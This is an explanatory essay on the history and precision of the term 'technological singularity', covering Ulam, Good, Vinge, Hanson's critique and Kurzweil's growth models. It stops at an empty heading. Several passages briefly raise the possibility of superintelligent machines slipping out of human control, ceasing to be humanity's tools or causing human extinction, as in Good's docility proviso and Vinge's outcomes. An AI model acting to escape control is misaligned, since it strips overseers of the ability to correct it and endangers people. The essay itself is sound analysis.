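# The word "Singularity" for social change driven by AI: why it was chosen, how it was used in the 2000s, and whether it is precise enough

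## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics, and how the word reached technology

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a name for a rapid and very large change in human affairs caused by technology. In most versions, artificial intelligence becomes at least as capable as people and then changes society so much that the change looks like a break in history. Mathematicians and physicists had long used the word for places where their equations break down, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later adopted it for a point beyond which people cannot predict. By the 2000s other writers were using it for rather different claims, which kept some parts of the original senses and dropped others.

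### Singularities in mathematics

A function is a rule that assigns a number to each value of another quantity, such as the size of an economy to each date. Most functions that scientists work with are smooth, meaning the curve has no gaps or corners and its slope is finite everywhere. A singularity is a point where a function loses a property of this kind.

A function can have a singularity without becoming infinite. The function 1/t has a singularity at t = 0, where it has no value, and it grows without limit as t shrinks towards zero. The absolute value of t (the size of t with any minus sign dropped) is zero at t = 0, but it also has a singularity there because its graph has a corner, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1.

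Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year until a certain morning and by 20% a year from then on. Its graph has a corner on that morning, which is a singularity in the strict sense even though every quantity stays finite. If the growth rate instead rises smoothly over a year, the corner becomes a tight bend and there is no singularity, though people living through the change would hardly care about the difference.

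### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Most people who hear the word think of infinity, though, and a small calculation shows what kind of growth reaches it. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. The first keeps growing at 2% forever, so dx/dt = 0.02x, where dx/dt is the rate at which x rises per year. This is exponential growth, and the solution is x = e^(0.02t). The second grows by a percentage proportional to its size, which is 2% when it stands at 1, 4% at 2 and 10% at 5, so dx/dt = 0.02x². This is hyperbolic growth, and the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.02t).

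| Year | Exponential quantity | Hyperbolic quantity | Yearly growth rate of the hyperbolic quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 10% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

After ten years the exponential quantity stands at 1.22 and the hyperbolic one at 1.25, and nobody could tell them apart in noisy data. They eventually separate because the exponential quantity always takes about 35 years to double, while the hyperbolic one takes 25 years to double the first time, 12.5 the second and 6.25 the third. This series of shrinking intervals is endless, but it adds up to exactly 50 years.

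Steady exponential growth has no special date. Any stretch of the curve looks like any other after a change of units, and the apparent "bend" in its graph moves when you rescale the vertical axis. Hyperbolic growth does have a special date, which you can calculate from the formula, the present size and the present growth rate.

The formula reaches infinity in finite time with any exponent above 1, not only with the square. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg gives the general form for the growth of knowledge: dX/dt = gX^φ, where g sets the pace and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. When φ equals 1, growth is exponential and X is finite at every date. An exponent only slightly above 1 can put the date of infinity much later. In the example above, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.1 moves it from year 50 to year 500.

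This supports a well-known complaint about the word. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, and that an exponential function has no mathematical singularity. He is right about the mathematics. He adds that even the claim of exponential growth depends on how one measures intelligence, since an exponential curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the hyperbolic curve, by contrast, still goes to infinity at year 50. But the complaint applies only to those who claim exponential growth throughout, because a sudden change from one growth rate to another would still produce a corner.

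Sandberg found hardly anyone who believes that growth will actually become infinite. Some economists reject growth models with a finite-time singularity because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this asks too much of a model. A formula can fit growth now and for some time to come, then fail before the date of the singularity because it leaves out something that starts to matter, such as a shortage of resources. On this reading, the infinity indicates that the present pattern of growth must give way to another, but not what that pattern will be. This seems a fair defence of the models, though it also means that the date in the formula only roughly marks the change.

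### Black holes: the centre and the horizon

The second picture comes from physics and has two parts that popular accounts often confuse. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that a black hole has a singularity at its centre, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Few physicists take this literally. Most think the theory fails there and must be replaced by a better one that nobody yet has.

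The event horizon, which is separate from the singularity, is the boundary around the black hole. Nothing inside it can get out, including light, so nobody outside can observe what happens within. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon lies about three kilometres from the centre. Nothing physical becomes infinite there, and according to general relativity a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it. In the coordinates of the earliest solution, however, one term does become infinite at the horizon, and physicists spoke of a singularity there for decades, until other coordinates made the infinity disappear.

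At the centre of a black hole, the known laws of physics fail for every observer. The horizon limits what an observer can see from a particular position, but events beyond it may be perfectly orderly. Vinge's point beyond which people cannot predict is much more like the horizon, even though "singularity" refers to the centre.

### Ulam's report of a conversation

Two short texts appear in nearly every history of the idea. The older is from a long memorial article that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society about his friend John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these appeared to be approaching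 "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on.

Much has been based on that one sentence, but Ulam gives no date for the conversation and doesn't make clear whether he or von Neumann used the word "singularity". A few lines earlier he quotes von Neumann directly, on the fear that people may one day lose interest in abstract science, but the remark about a singularity has no quotation marks. In a December letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) called his first draft hasty and uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes.

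The sentence also leaves out what most later readers bring to it. It mentions no thinking machines and no rise in intelligence, only technology in general and its effect on how people live. Vinge saw this. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress and not of superhuman intellect, which for Vinge was the whole point. (Vinge also credited the word to von Neumann outright, which is more than Ulam's sentence supports.)

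In mathematics, "essential singularity" is a technical term, and it does not describe the hyperbolic curve. That curve has a pole at year 50, where the function goes to infinity in a regular way, and multiplying it by (1 − 0.02t) removes the singularity. Multiplying by such a factor, however many times, does not remove an essential singularity. The standard example is e^(1/t) at t = 0. The function falls to zero as t approaches 0 from below but grows without limit as t approaches 0 from above, so the trend on one side is no guide to the other. If t may be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often, however close t stays to 0.

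If Ulam meant "essential singularity" strictly, he was describing a point where extrapolation fails, without claiming that anything becomes infinite. The next page of the article offers a little support for this reading. Ulam says there that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", which is a mathematical method for extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. Singularities obstruct that method. But Ulam doesn't explain "essential", and he may have meant only "fundamental".

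### Good's intelligence explosion

The other text describes the machines but doesn't use the word "singularity". I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war, tried out the argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, the year of Ulam's article. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he imagines a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that can design a better one. At that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur", and people hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a "critical size", so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. The phrase "critical size" suggests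 that he was thinking of a nuclear chain reaction, which is fast and violent but finite.

The version that everyone quotes came a few years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins with a definition: an ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then takes only a few steps:

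1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than any person, and could design machines better than itself.
3. Those machines could do the same in turn, so that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

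Writers often leave out the proviso in the last step. Walsh and Sandberg both end their quotations just before it. Good took it seriously enough to write that the value of such a machine would be enormous "although the sign is uncertain". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". That phrase touches on the failure of prediction that Vinge later made central, but Good does not develop the idea.

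The step to better machines is fairly secure, because a machine that by definition beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. But "unquestionably" is too strong, because machines could keep improving for ever without an explosion. Walsh gives a simple counterexample in which each improvement is half the size of the one before. If the first improvement is from 1 to 1.5, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, and never passes 2.

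Good does not say how large each improvement is or how long it takes, and the outcome depends on both. If each generation is 10% better than the last and takes the same time to build, intelligence grows exponentially. If each generation is 10% better but takes half as long to build as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a finite period and the curve has a true singularity. With Walsh's shrinking gains, intelligence levels off. Good's text is compatible with all three outcomes.

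Sandberg sees in both texts the idea that faster technological change quickly leads to a state in which the present human condition is in question. The texts share little else. Later writers used Ulam's word when discussing Good's machine, and "the Singularity" has often meant the intelligence explosion ever since.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Later versions of the argument rely on two terms that Good did not use. Human-level AI is a machine that can do intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is a mind, artificial or enhanced, that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Good's ultraintelligent machine is close to a superintelligence, but his definition covers only machines and requires them to surpass people in every intellectual activity.

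"Human-level" is the vaguer of the two terms because people differ greatly in intelligence. Walsh asks whether a machine must pass average intelligence or that of the cleverest person who ever lived, and he sees no reason why either should be a tipping point. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Walsh quotes, uses "AI" for a system at the human level and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. A system could barely qualify as AI+ and still fall well short of superintelligence.

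The distance between the levels matters because Good's argument starts from the top one. He did consider how a machine might reach it. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since there was an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary ability were possible, one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent, though he presented this as a guess.

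Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion. Walsh expected machines to pass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway improvement improbable, because people might have to program most of the gains themselves, with great effort. Sandberg describes how steady progress could look sudden, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this case, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. Observers notice little progress for years because they are poor at distinguishing levels of ability below their own. Then machine intelligence crosses the narrow range between the least and most intelligent people, and observers see a leap.

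## Vinge's view: a point beyond which people cannot predict

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the word its modern use. Between 1982 and 2007 he explained several times why he had chosen it. His main reason, which hardly changed, was that people cannot foresee what will happen after technology produces minds greater than human ones. He was much less consistent about how much they cannot foresee.

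### The panel and the magazine column

Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used the term in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled reasoning that things would be very different soon after anyone built a mind equal to a human one, and that the result would be in some sense unknowable "since the creative impetus would not be from us". He gave both accounts about twenty years after the panel, and the dictionary's earliest printed example is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, he calls that column his first "in-print fling at the Singularity".

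In the column he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Strictly, the comparison fits a black hole's event horizon better than its centre.

He also thought that this singularity already troubled science-fiction writers, himself included. In his view, a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. He told Blaschke that he liked both hard science fiction, which keeps close to known science, and stories about interstellar empires. But such empires now seemed likely to arise only after the human era, and this was a problem because neither he nor his readers were posthuman. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) he got around it by dividing the galaxy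 into Zones that limit how far technology can go.

So Vinge first ran into the limit as a problem in writing fiction. That makes the idea more concrete, but it is also a reason for caution, because a future could easily be too strange for a novel and still allow some forecasts. A novelist needs a detailed world and characters readers can follow, while a forecaster may need only a few general statements.

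### Greater minds as the essence

Ten years later Vinge wrote the idea up for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be the creation of minds with greater than human intelligence, and he listed four ways in which this might happen:

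- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, and thought it was very likely a much easier route, since humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. For a 2005 talk, he added distributed systems made of very many small parts to his list of routes, and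 he counted improvements from bioscience as a kind of IA.

The routes have only their result in common, and that result distinguishes Vinge's view from von Neumann's. In the 2001 interview, Vinge acknowledged that von Neumann, as Ulam reported him, also expected progress to make the situation unknowable.

Vinge insisted on greater-than-human minds because he expected rapid progress without them to stall, not to lead to the same unpredictability. It would leave "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was following the biologist Gunther Stent, who in 1969 had predicted a golden age that would also be the end of progress. In 1998 Vinge applied this idea to nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things molecule by molecule. He agreed that it would not lead to a singularity without superintelligence, because the tools and the design problems would become so complex that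 progress as a whole would level off.

On this view, the human mind limits progress. The economist Robin Hanson disputed that in the same year, pointing out that groups already understand things that no single member does and manage systems too complex for any one person. If he is right, progress could continue without superhuman minds, and von Neumann's version would not need Vinge's addition.

### The reasons Vinge gave in 2005

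Vinge (2005) gave the fullest explanation of the name on a slide at the Accelerating Change conference. He asked why anyone should call this transition the "Technological Singularity" and answered with two analogies and a joke.

Vinge drew analogies with singularities in mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where "some regularity property is lost", though he added that nothing need become infinite there. In physics, he described a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He also joked that the Singularity is the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism.

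Vinge had already made the same point about infinity in 1998, when he conceded that the suggestion of something "going infinite" was probably the label's greatest weakness. Walsh's complaint about exponential growth therefore does not apply to Vinge's view, because he never derived the Singularity from a growth formula that goes to infinity.

The mathematical analogy doesn't fully support Vinge's claim that people cannot predict what follows. In 1998 he described it as a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. In the earlier example of an economy that jumps from 2% growth to 20%, the old growth rate is useless after the jump, but a new rate describes what follows, and a well-informed person might even have predicted it. The failure of one model doesn't show that every other model will fail. The claim about prediction therefore has to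 rest on the physical analogy, and ultimately on an argument about minds that neither analogy contains.

Some people who discussed the idea with Vinge preferred the word "horizon", since a horizon moves back as you approach it. In the posts collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way. He still kept "singularity", partly because "horizon" implies that the traveller remains the same person. He thought the change from a four-cell embryo to a child is so large that it would be odd to say the embryo had merely moved on to better things.

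### The argument for unpredictability

Vinge's most vivid statement of the limit comes from a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking about the very long term, on 15 February 2007. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, told his audience that people could plausibly create, or become, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Events after that would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He never set the argument out formally, but his texts supply these steps:

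1. Technology produces minds that surpass human ones, by any of the routes above.
2. Those minds, and no longer people, then drive further progress.
3. They drive it much faster than people did, and part of what they produce is still greater minds.
4. A lesser mind cannot work out what a much greater one will think of or do.
5. People therefore cannot predict the world that follows.

The second step is easy to accept if one accepts the first. To support the third, Vinge compared how natural selection and people solve problems. Natural selection tests each solution in the real world, over generations. People run "what if" trials in their heads, which for many problems is thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials faster still would be ahead of people by a similar margin. The argument is suggestive, but it relies on a single past transition to forecast the size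 of another.

The argument depends most on the fourth step, which Vinge supported mainly with comparisons to animals: chimpanzees, goldfish and finally the flatworm. The choice of animal matters because a chimpanzee can anticipate much of what its keeper will do, while a flatworm cannot imagine opera or anything else. If flatworms cannot imagine opera because they have no imagination at all, we can learn little from the comparison about creatures that have some.

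### Hanson's critique

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to transform the human condition with technology. Hanson published the results as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998).

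In his own comment he attacked the third and fourth steps separately. He wrote that some people picture an engineer working to make itself 1% smarter. If the first improvement takes a year and each later one is equally hard, the slightly smarter engineer finishes the second in 1/1.01 of a year, and each one after that takes less time. The intervals add up to 101 years, after which intelligence is infinite.

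But each improvement may be harder than the one before. If each is 1% harder, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence, each improvement takes a full year, and growth is merely exponential. Hanson gave reasons to expect something like this, since people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of more schooling eventually falls. Computers had made chip designers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip), because the designs had become harder too. He added that faster thinking cuts the cost of some kinds of production once, which raises world output once but does not by itself make it grow faster from then on.

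He disputed the fourth step, arguing that minds do not form a single ranking in which each is unable to understand the one above. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly, have a general language, and know a fair amount about different sorts of minds, so he expected them to understand much about minds more capable than their own, at least if someone explained any new concepts. He thought the view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at an opaque wall.

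Hanson's argument is a good answer to the goldfish comparison, but it doesn't refute all of Vinge's claim. It supports the view that people could understand a posthuman world once it arrived, while Vinge needed only the weaker point that they cannot describe it beforehand. Understanding something when a patient teacher explains it is much easier than working it out in advance. A medieval monk could have learned how a transistor works, but he could hardly have predicted one.

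Other commentators tried to say what would still be true after the Singularity. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to laws of nature that limit any mind, however intelligent. Relativity very probably rules out signals faster than light, and quantum mechanics rules out a device that copies unknown quantum states. He was less sure that anyone could forecast social and political institutions, which nobody forecasts well even in the existing world.

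The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that if several superintelligent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable, and that superintelligence would probably spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light. The first forecast depends on there being several competitors, which Bostrom doubted, and the second is bold. Still, they show that people can reason about what happens after the Singularity without knowing what superintelligent minds would be thinking.

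### What Vinge conceded

Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim that people could not comprehend superhuman minds. But over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed" picture increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, while the unconscious part supplied it with extraordinarily good intuitions. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

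In *Singularity* (1998), a post to the email list on 7 September, Hanson said he could hardly object to this wording, but he questioned the timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would accept that their descendants in a billion years might be hard to imagine, but Vinge expected the same transformation within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson argued that if Vinge's reason was that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, history did not fit it well. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without much effect on the rate of progress.

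Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that computers might matter only above some threshold, and that their total power was still small compared with that of human brains. He may be right, and that would explain why the record shows nothing yet, but it also means the record offers no support.

The exchange ended in some frustration on 16 September, when Hanson wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This is harsh, because Vinge had also made a claim about understanding. But Hanson had a point, because although Vinge held strong opinions about how soon and how fast the change would come, he did not treat them as part of the concept.

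### Unknowable in detail, or in every respect

How strongly Vinge put the claim depended a good deal on the occasion.

| Year | Occasion | Vinge's words about what comes after |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | *Omni* column, in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction | "far beyond our understanding" |
| 1995 | *Wired* interview, in a collection of predictions at Elon University | "completely unknowable" |
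| 1998 | Replies to Hanson's commentators, by Vinge | "qualitatively less understandable" |
| 2003 | Interview with Blaschke | "intrinsically unknowable" |
| 2005 | Conference slides by Vinge | "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" |
| 2007 | Long Now talk by Vinge | "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" |

The strong version of Vinge's view cannot be right as it stands, and the best evidence against it is his own writing, which makes predictions about a world he elsewhere called unknowable. In the 1993 paper he expected superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He was sure they would not be humanity's tools. In 1998 he suggested that they might be able to reach any goal people can state and objectively measure, though he accepted that Nielsen had found exceptions.

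People may still know some general facts about that world, but very few particulars. Finney gave the example of a butterfly, which knows nothing of human society but treats a person as a large animal to avoid. This simple model is often right at the level of detail that matters to a butterfly. Bostrom described a harder case, in which people know that a superintelligence wants to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. They could expect it to pursue that goal, yet might have no idea what arrangement of matter would achieve it or what the resulting experiences would feel like.

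The weaker claim is believable, but it fits other events as well. The first farmers, for example, could not have described a stock exchange. Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the discussion, observed that large companies already make things too complex for any one person to fully understand, such as the Boeing 747. He thought that by that standard the Singularity had already happened or was under way. Vinge recalled that someone in the audience at the 1982 meeting had made a similar point about one gentle version of the idea, saying it had happened centuries ago.

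Vinge could answer in two ways. He thought that the coming change was far larger than printing, farming or fire, and in 2005 he named the rise of humankind among the animals as perhaps the closest parallel. He could also distinguish the Singularity by its cause, since none of those inventions produced a mind greater than a human one. The second answer seems safer because it gives a test that doesn't depend on how surprised people feel. It also makes unpredictability a consequence that Vinge expected of the Singularity rather than part of its definition. Bostrom had asked whether, if superintelligence arrived suddenly and people could still predict a good deal, there would have been no Singularity or Vinge would just have been wrong about its nature. He called the question purely verbal but worth settling. Saying that Vinge was wrong about the Singularity's nature fits his emphasis on superhuman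 minds better.

### Good outcomes, bad outcomes and no Singularity

If nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have grounds for hope or fear about it. Bostrom concluded that people who believed the strong claim would have no reason to steer events, since they could not tell where any action led. Vinge did want to steer events, and in 1993 he listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes. He thought it might be even more frightening if minds equal to human ones survived as narrow components inside larger machines. At the other extreme, he imagined people becoming their own successors and living as long as the universe allows.

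Vinge compared the start of the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He said that people were free to set the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right small action might not be clear. In 2005 he favoured intelligence amplification (IA) because it might let researchers keep up as events accelerated, and because he saw more hope in a transition over years than in one over hours. But he also took seriously a friend's warning that people carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history, which a machine designed from scratch need not have.

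Vinge never treated the event as certain. In September 1998 he ranked the possible futures by likelihood and put "no Singularity" second, because he thought programmers might never learn to manage complexity. He expressed this worry as a mock law, without claiming it was true: a software system's best performance rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Under this law, ten doublings of hardware power, about a thousandfold increase, would bring ten equal steps of improvement in software and no runaway growth.

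Vinge's 2007 talk considered what might happen without a Singularity. He said that a Singularity would, almost by definition, make long-term thinking impractical, so planning more than fifty years ahead could matter greatly only if one did not occur. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which large software projects collapse, demand for better hardware disappears and Moore's law stops, although no physical barrier is apparent. He then described a return to nuclear confrontation, a long and peaceful golden age, and a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age.

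His main recommendation was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that one disaster could not kill everyone. Getting a kilogram into low orbit then cost $5,000 to $10,000, and he urged people to reject any large human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut that price at least tenfold.

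## Kurzweil's view: the outcome of steadily accelerating technology

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his work on text and speech recognition, uses the word for the result of a trend. He thinks that the development of life, and then of technology, has been speeding up since the first cells and will continue to do so, whereas Vinge expected progress to change its character once minds greater than human ones took charge of it. For Kurzweil, the Singularity is the time when progress becomes too fast for ordinary people to follow.

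Kurzweil's best-known definition comes from *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. It describes the Singularity as a coming period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". The definition mentions neither artificial intelligence nor any limit to prediction, although both come up later in the chapter. It also doesn't specify how fast the change must be. Farming transformed human life irreversibly too, but over thousands of years, so the definition depends heavily on speed, for which Kurzweil relies on a law and a number.

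### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and claims that both follow the same pattern:

1. Each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses. Engineers, for example, design new computers with the help of existing ones.
2. The "returns" of the process, such as its speed and cost-effectiveness, therefore grow exponentially.
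3. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the percentage growth rate itself rises.
4. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits. A new one then takes over, and exponential growth continues.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought over the twentieth century. It starts with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census and runs through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law covers only the last of these five technologies. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

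He also gives a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing people do. With constant spending, dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending grows as e^(at), the equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W. Starting from W = 1, its solution is W = exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)], a "double exponential" whose growth rate rises exponentially. (The formula Kurzweil prints for this step is a slip. It has t² in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line.)

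A double exponential is very steep but finite at every date. This result depends on the first assumption, because if V rose with the square of W, growth would be hyperbolic and V and W would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative, since separate innovations usually multiply each other's effects, but he doesn't follow this up.

For technology as a whole, Kurzweil uses a looser measure, the rate of "paradigm shifts" (fundamental changes of method), which he says doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. You can get close to this figure by counting each decade at the rate reached by its end. The first ten years count at twice the rate of 2000, the next ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800. By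 either method, the century would bring roughly a thousand times as much progress as the one before.

Kurzweil adds that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continues the series and argues that it soon becomes absurd. If each interval were half the one before, they would add up to 28 years and progress would be infinite in 2028. Readers could mistakenly infer this halving from Kurzweil's wording, but his law doesn't imply it. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the third interval is nearly five years and the fourth about three and a half, and the total grows without limit as more are added.

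### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

The 2001 essay gives no date for the Singularity. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) sets it at 2045, because he expects the machine intelligence built that year to be a billion times as powerful as the human race was in 2005. The comparison is of computing power, measured in calculations per second. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument from the book.

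Kurzweil estimates that 10^16 calculations per second can do the work of one human brain, so ten billion people have a capacity of about 10^26. He expects the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, which is a billion purchases of $1,000 each. The rest is multiplication:

| Period | Calculations per second for $1,000 | New capacity built each year | Compared with all human brains |
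|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030s | 10^17 | 10^26 | equal |
| Mid-2040s | 10^26 | 10^35 | a billion times greater |

So the billion is the number of thousand-dollar purchases in a trillion dollars. At that level of spending, the criterion is met when $1,000 buys as much computing as all human brains together. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil put this milestone at around 2049 but did not call it the Singularity.

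The date also depends on step 3 of the law. If computing power per dollar doubles once a year, a billionfold increase takes thirty years, so an increase that starts in the early 2030s ends in the early 2060s. To reach a billionfold by 2045, computing power per dollar has to double about twice a year.

AI Impacts finds it unclear why, if the mid-2040s will be profoundly disruptive, the early 2030s would not be too, since Kurzweil expects machines to match the whole of humanity by then. Kurzweil's stated reason is only that the earlier change would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts suggests that the factor of a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something drastic should have happened. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than a date.

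The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough, and expects researchers to learn the "software of intelligence" by studying the brain with scanners whose resolution doubles every year. AI Impacts objects that he never estimates how many years this will take or compares it with hardware progress, so the software might not be ready in time.

### Why he keeps the word

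In Vinge's version, a model of the future breaks down. Kurzweil applies the term to the rate of progress itself, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, and by his own account nothing breaks down. *The Six Epochs* says that growth rates "will still be finite", with no mathematical discontinuity, but will be so extreme that the changes "will appear to rupture the fabric of human history". Kurzweil limits even this appearance to biological people who have not enhanced themselves.

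This makes his use of the mathematical term rather strained. He explains that mathematicians adopted "singularity" for a value that exceeds every finite limit, and gives the example of 1/x near zero. This definition is narrower than the actual mathematical meaning, which also covers corners in a curve, and his own curves lack the feature it describes.

His second reason is the event horizon. He says it is hard to see past the Singularity, as it is hard to see into a black hole, and asks how limited biological brains could imagine what a vastly more intelligent civilisation will think and do. But physicists draw conclusions about the inside of black holes without having been there, and Kurzweil believes people can similarly make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity, and makes many himself.

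The comparison to a horizon suits Kurzweil's view better than the comparison to infinity. A traveller falling into a large black hole notices nothing special at the horizon, and Kurzweil expects people who merge with their technology to keep up with events and find no break in them. Only people who do not keep up would see a Singularity in this sense.

### Whether an exponential curve has a special point

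*The Six Epochs* puts the present near the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. As the first section explained, the position of that bend depends on the scale of the graph. *The Singularity is Nonsense* therefore objects to the name, because no point on such a curve is singular. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* says that a literal singularity would need faster-than-exponential growth, which there is no known theoretical reason to expect.

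Kurzweil, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answers with an example from the history of the internet. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three yearly doublings, only a few thousand scientists were interested. A later rise from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, although it has exactly the same shape on a logarithmic graph.

This is a good reply, and it shows where a special point can come from. The curve doesn't supply one, but something outside the curve may, such as the number of people who might want to go online. Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads works in the same way. The pads double every few days, and seven doublings take them from less than 1% of a lake to all of it while the owner is on holiday. The last week is special because the lake has a certain size. (The size of the lake is also what stops the growth, which Kurzweil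 does not mention.)

Human intelligence is the obvious outside standard for machine intelligence, so parity with one brain or with all of them is a fairly natural threshold, while a billion times all of them is not. Kurzweil points out that exponential growth makes dates robust, since an error of several orders of magnitude in estimating the brain's capacity moves them by only a few years. That helps if a threshold has been measured badly, but it doesn't help in choosing one. On his own figures, the choice between parity and a billion times all human brains changes the date by more than a decade.

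### S-curves

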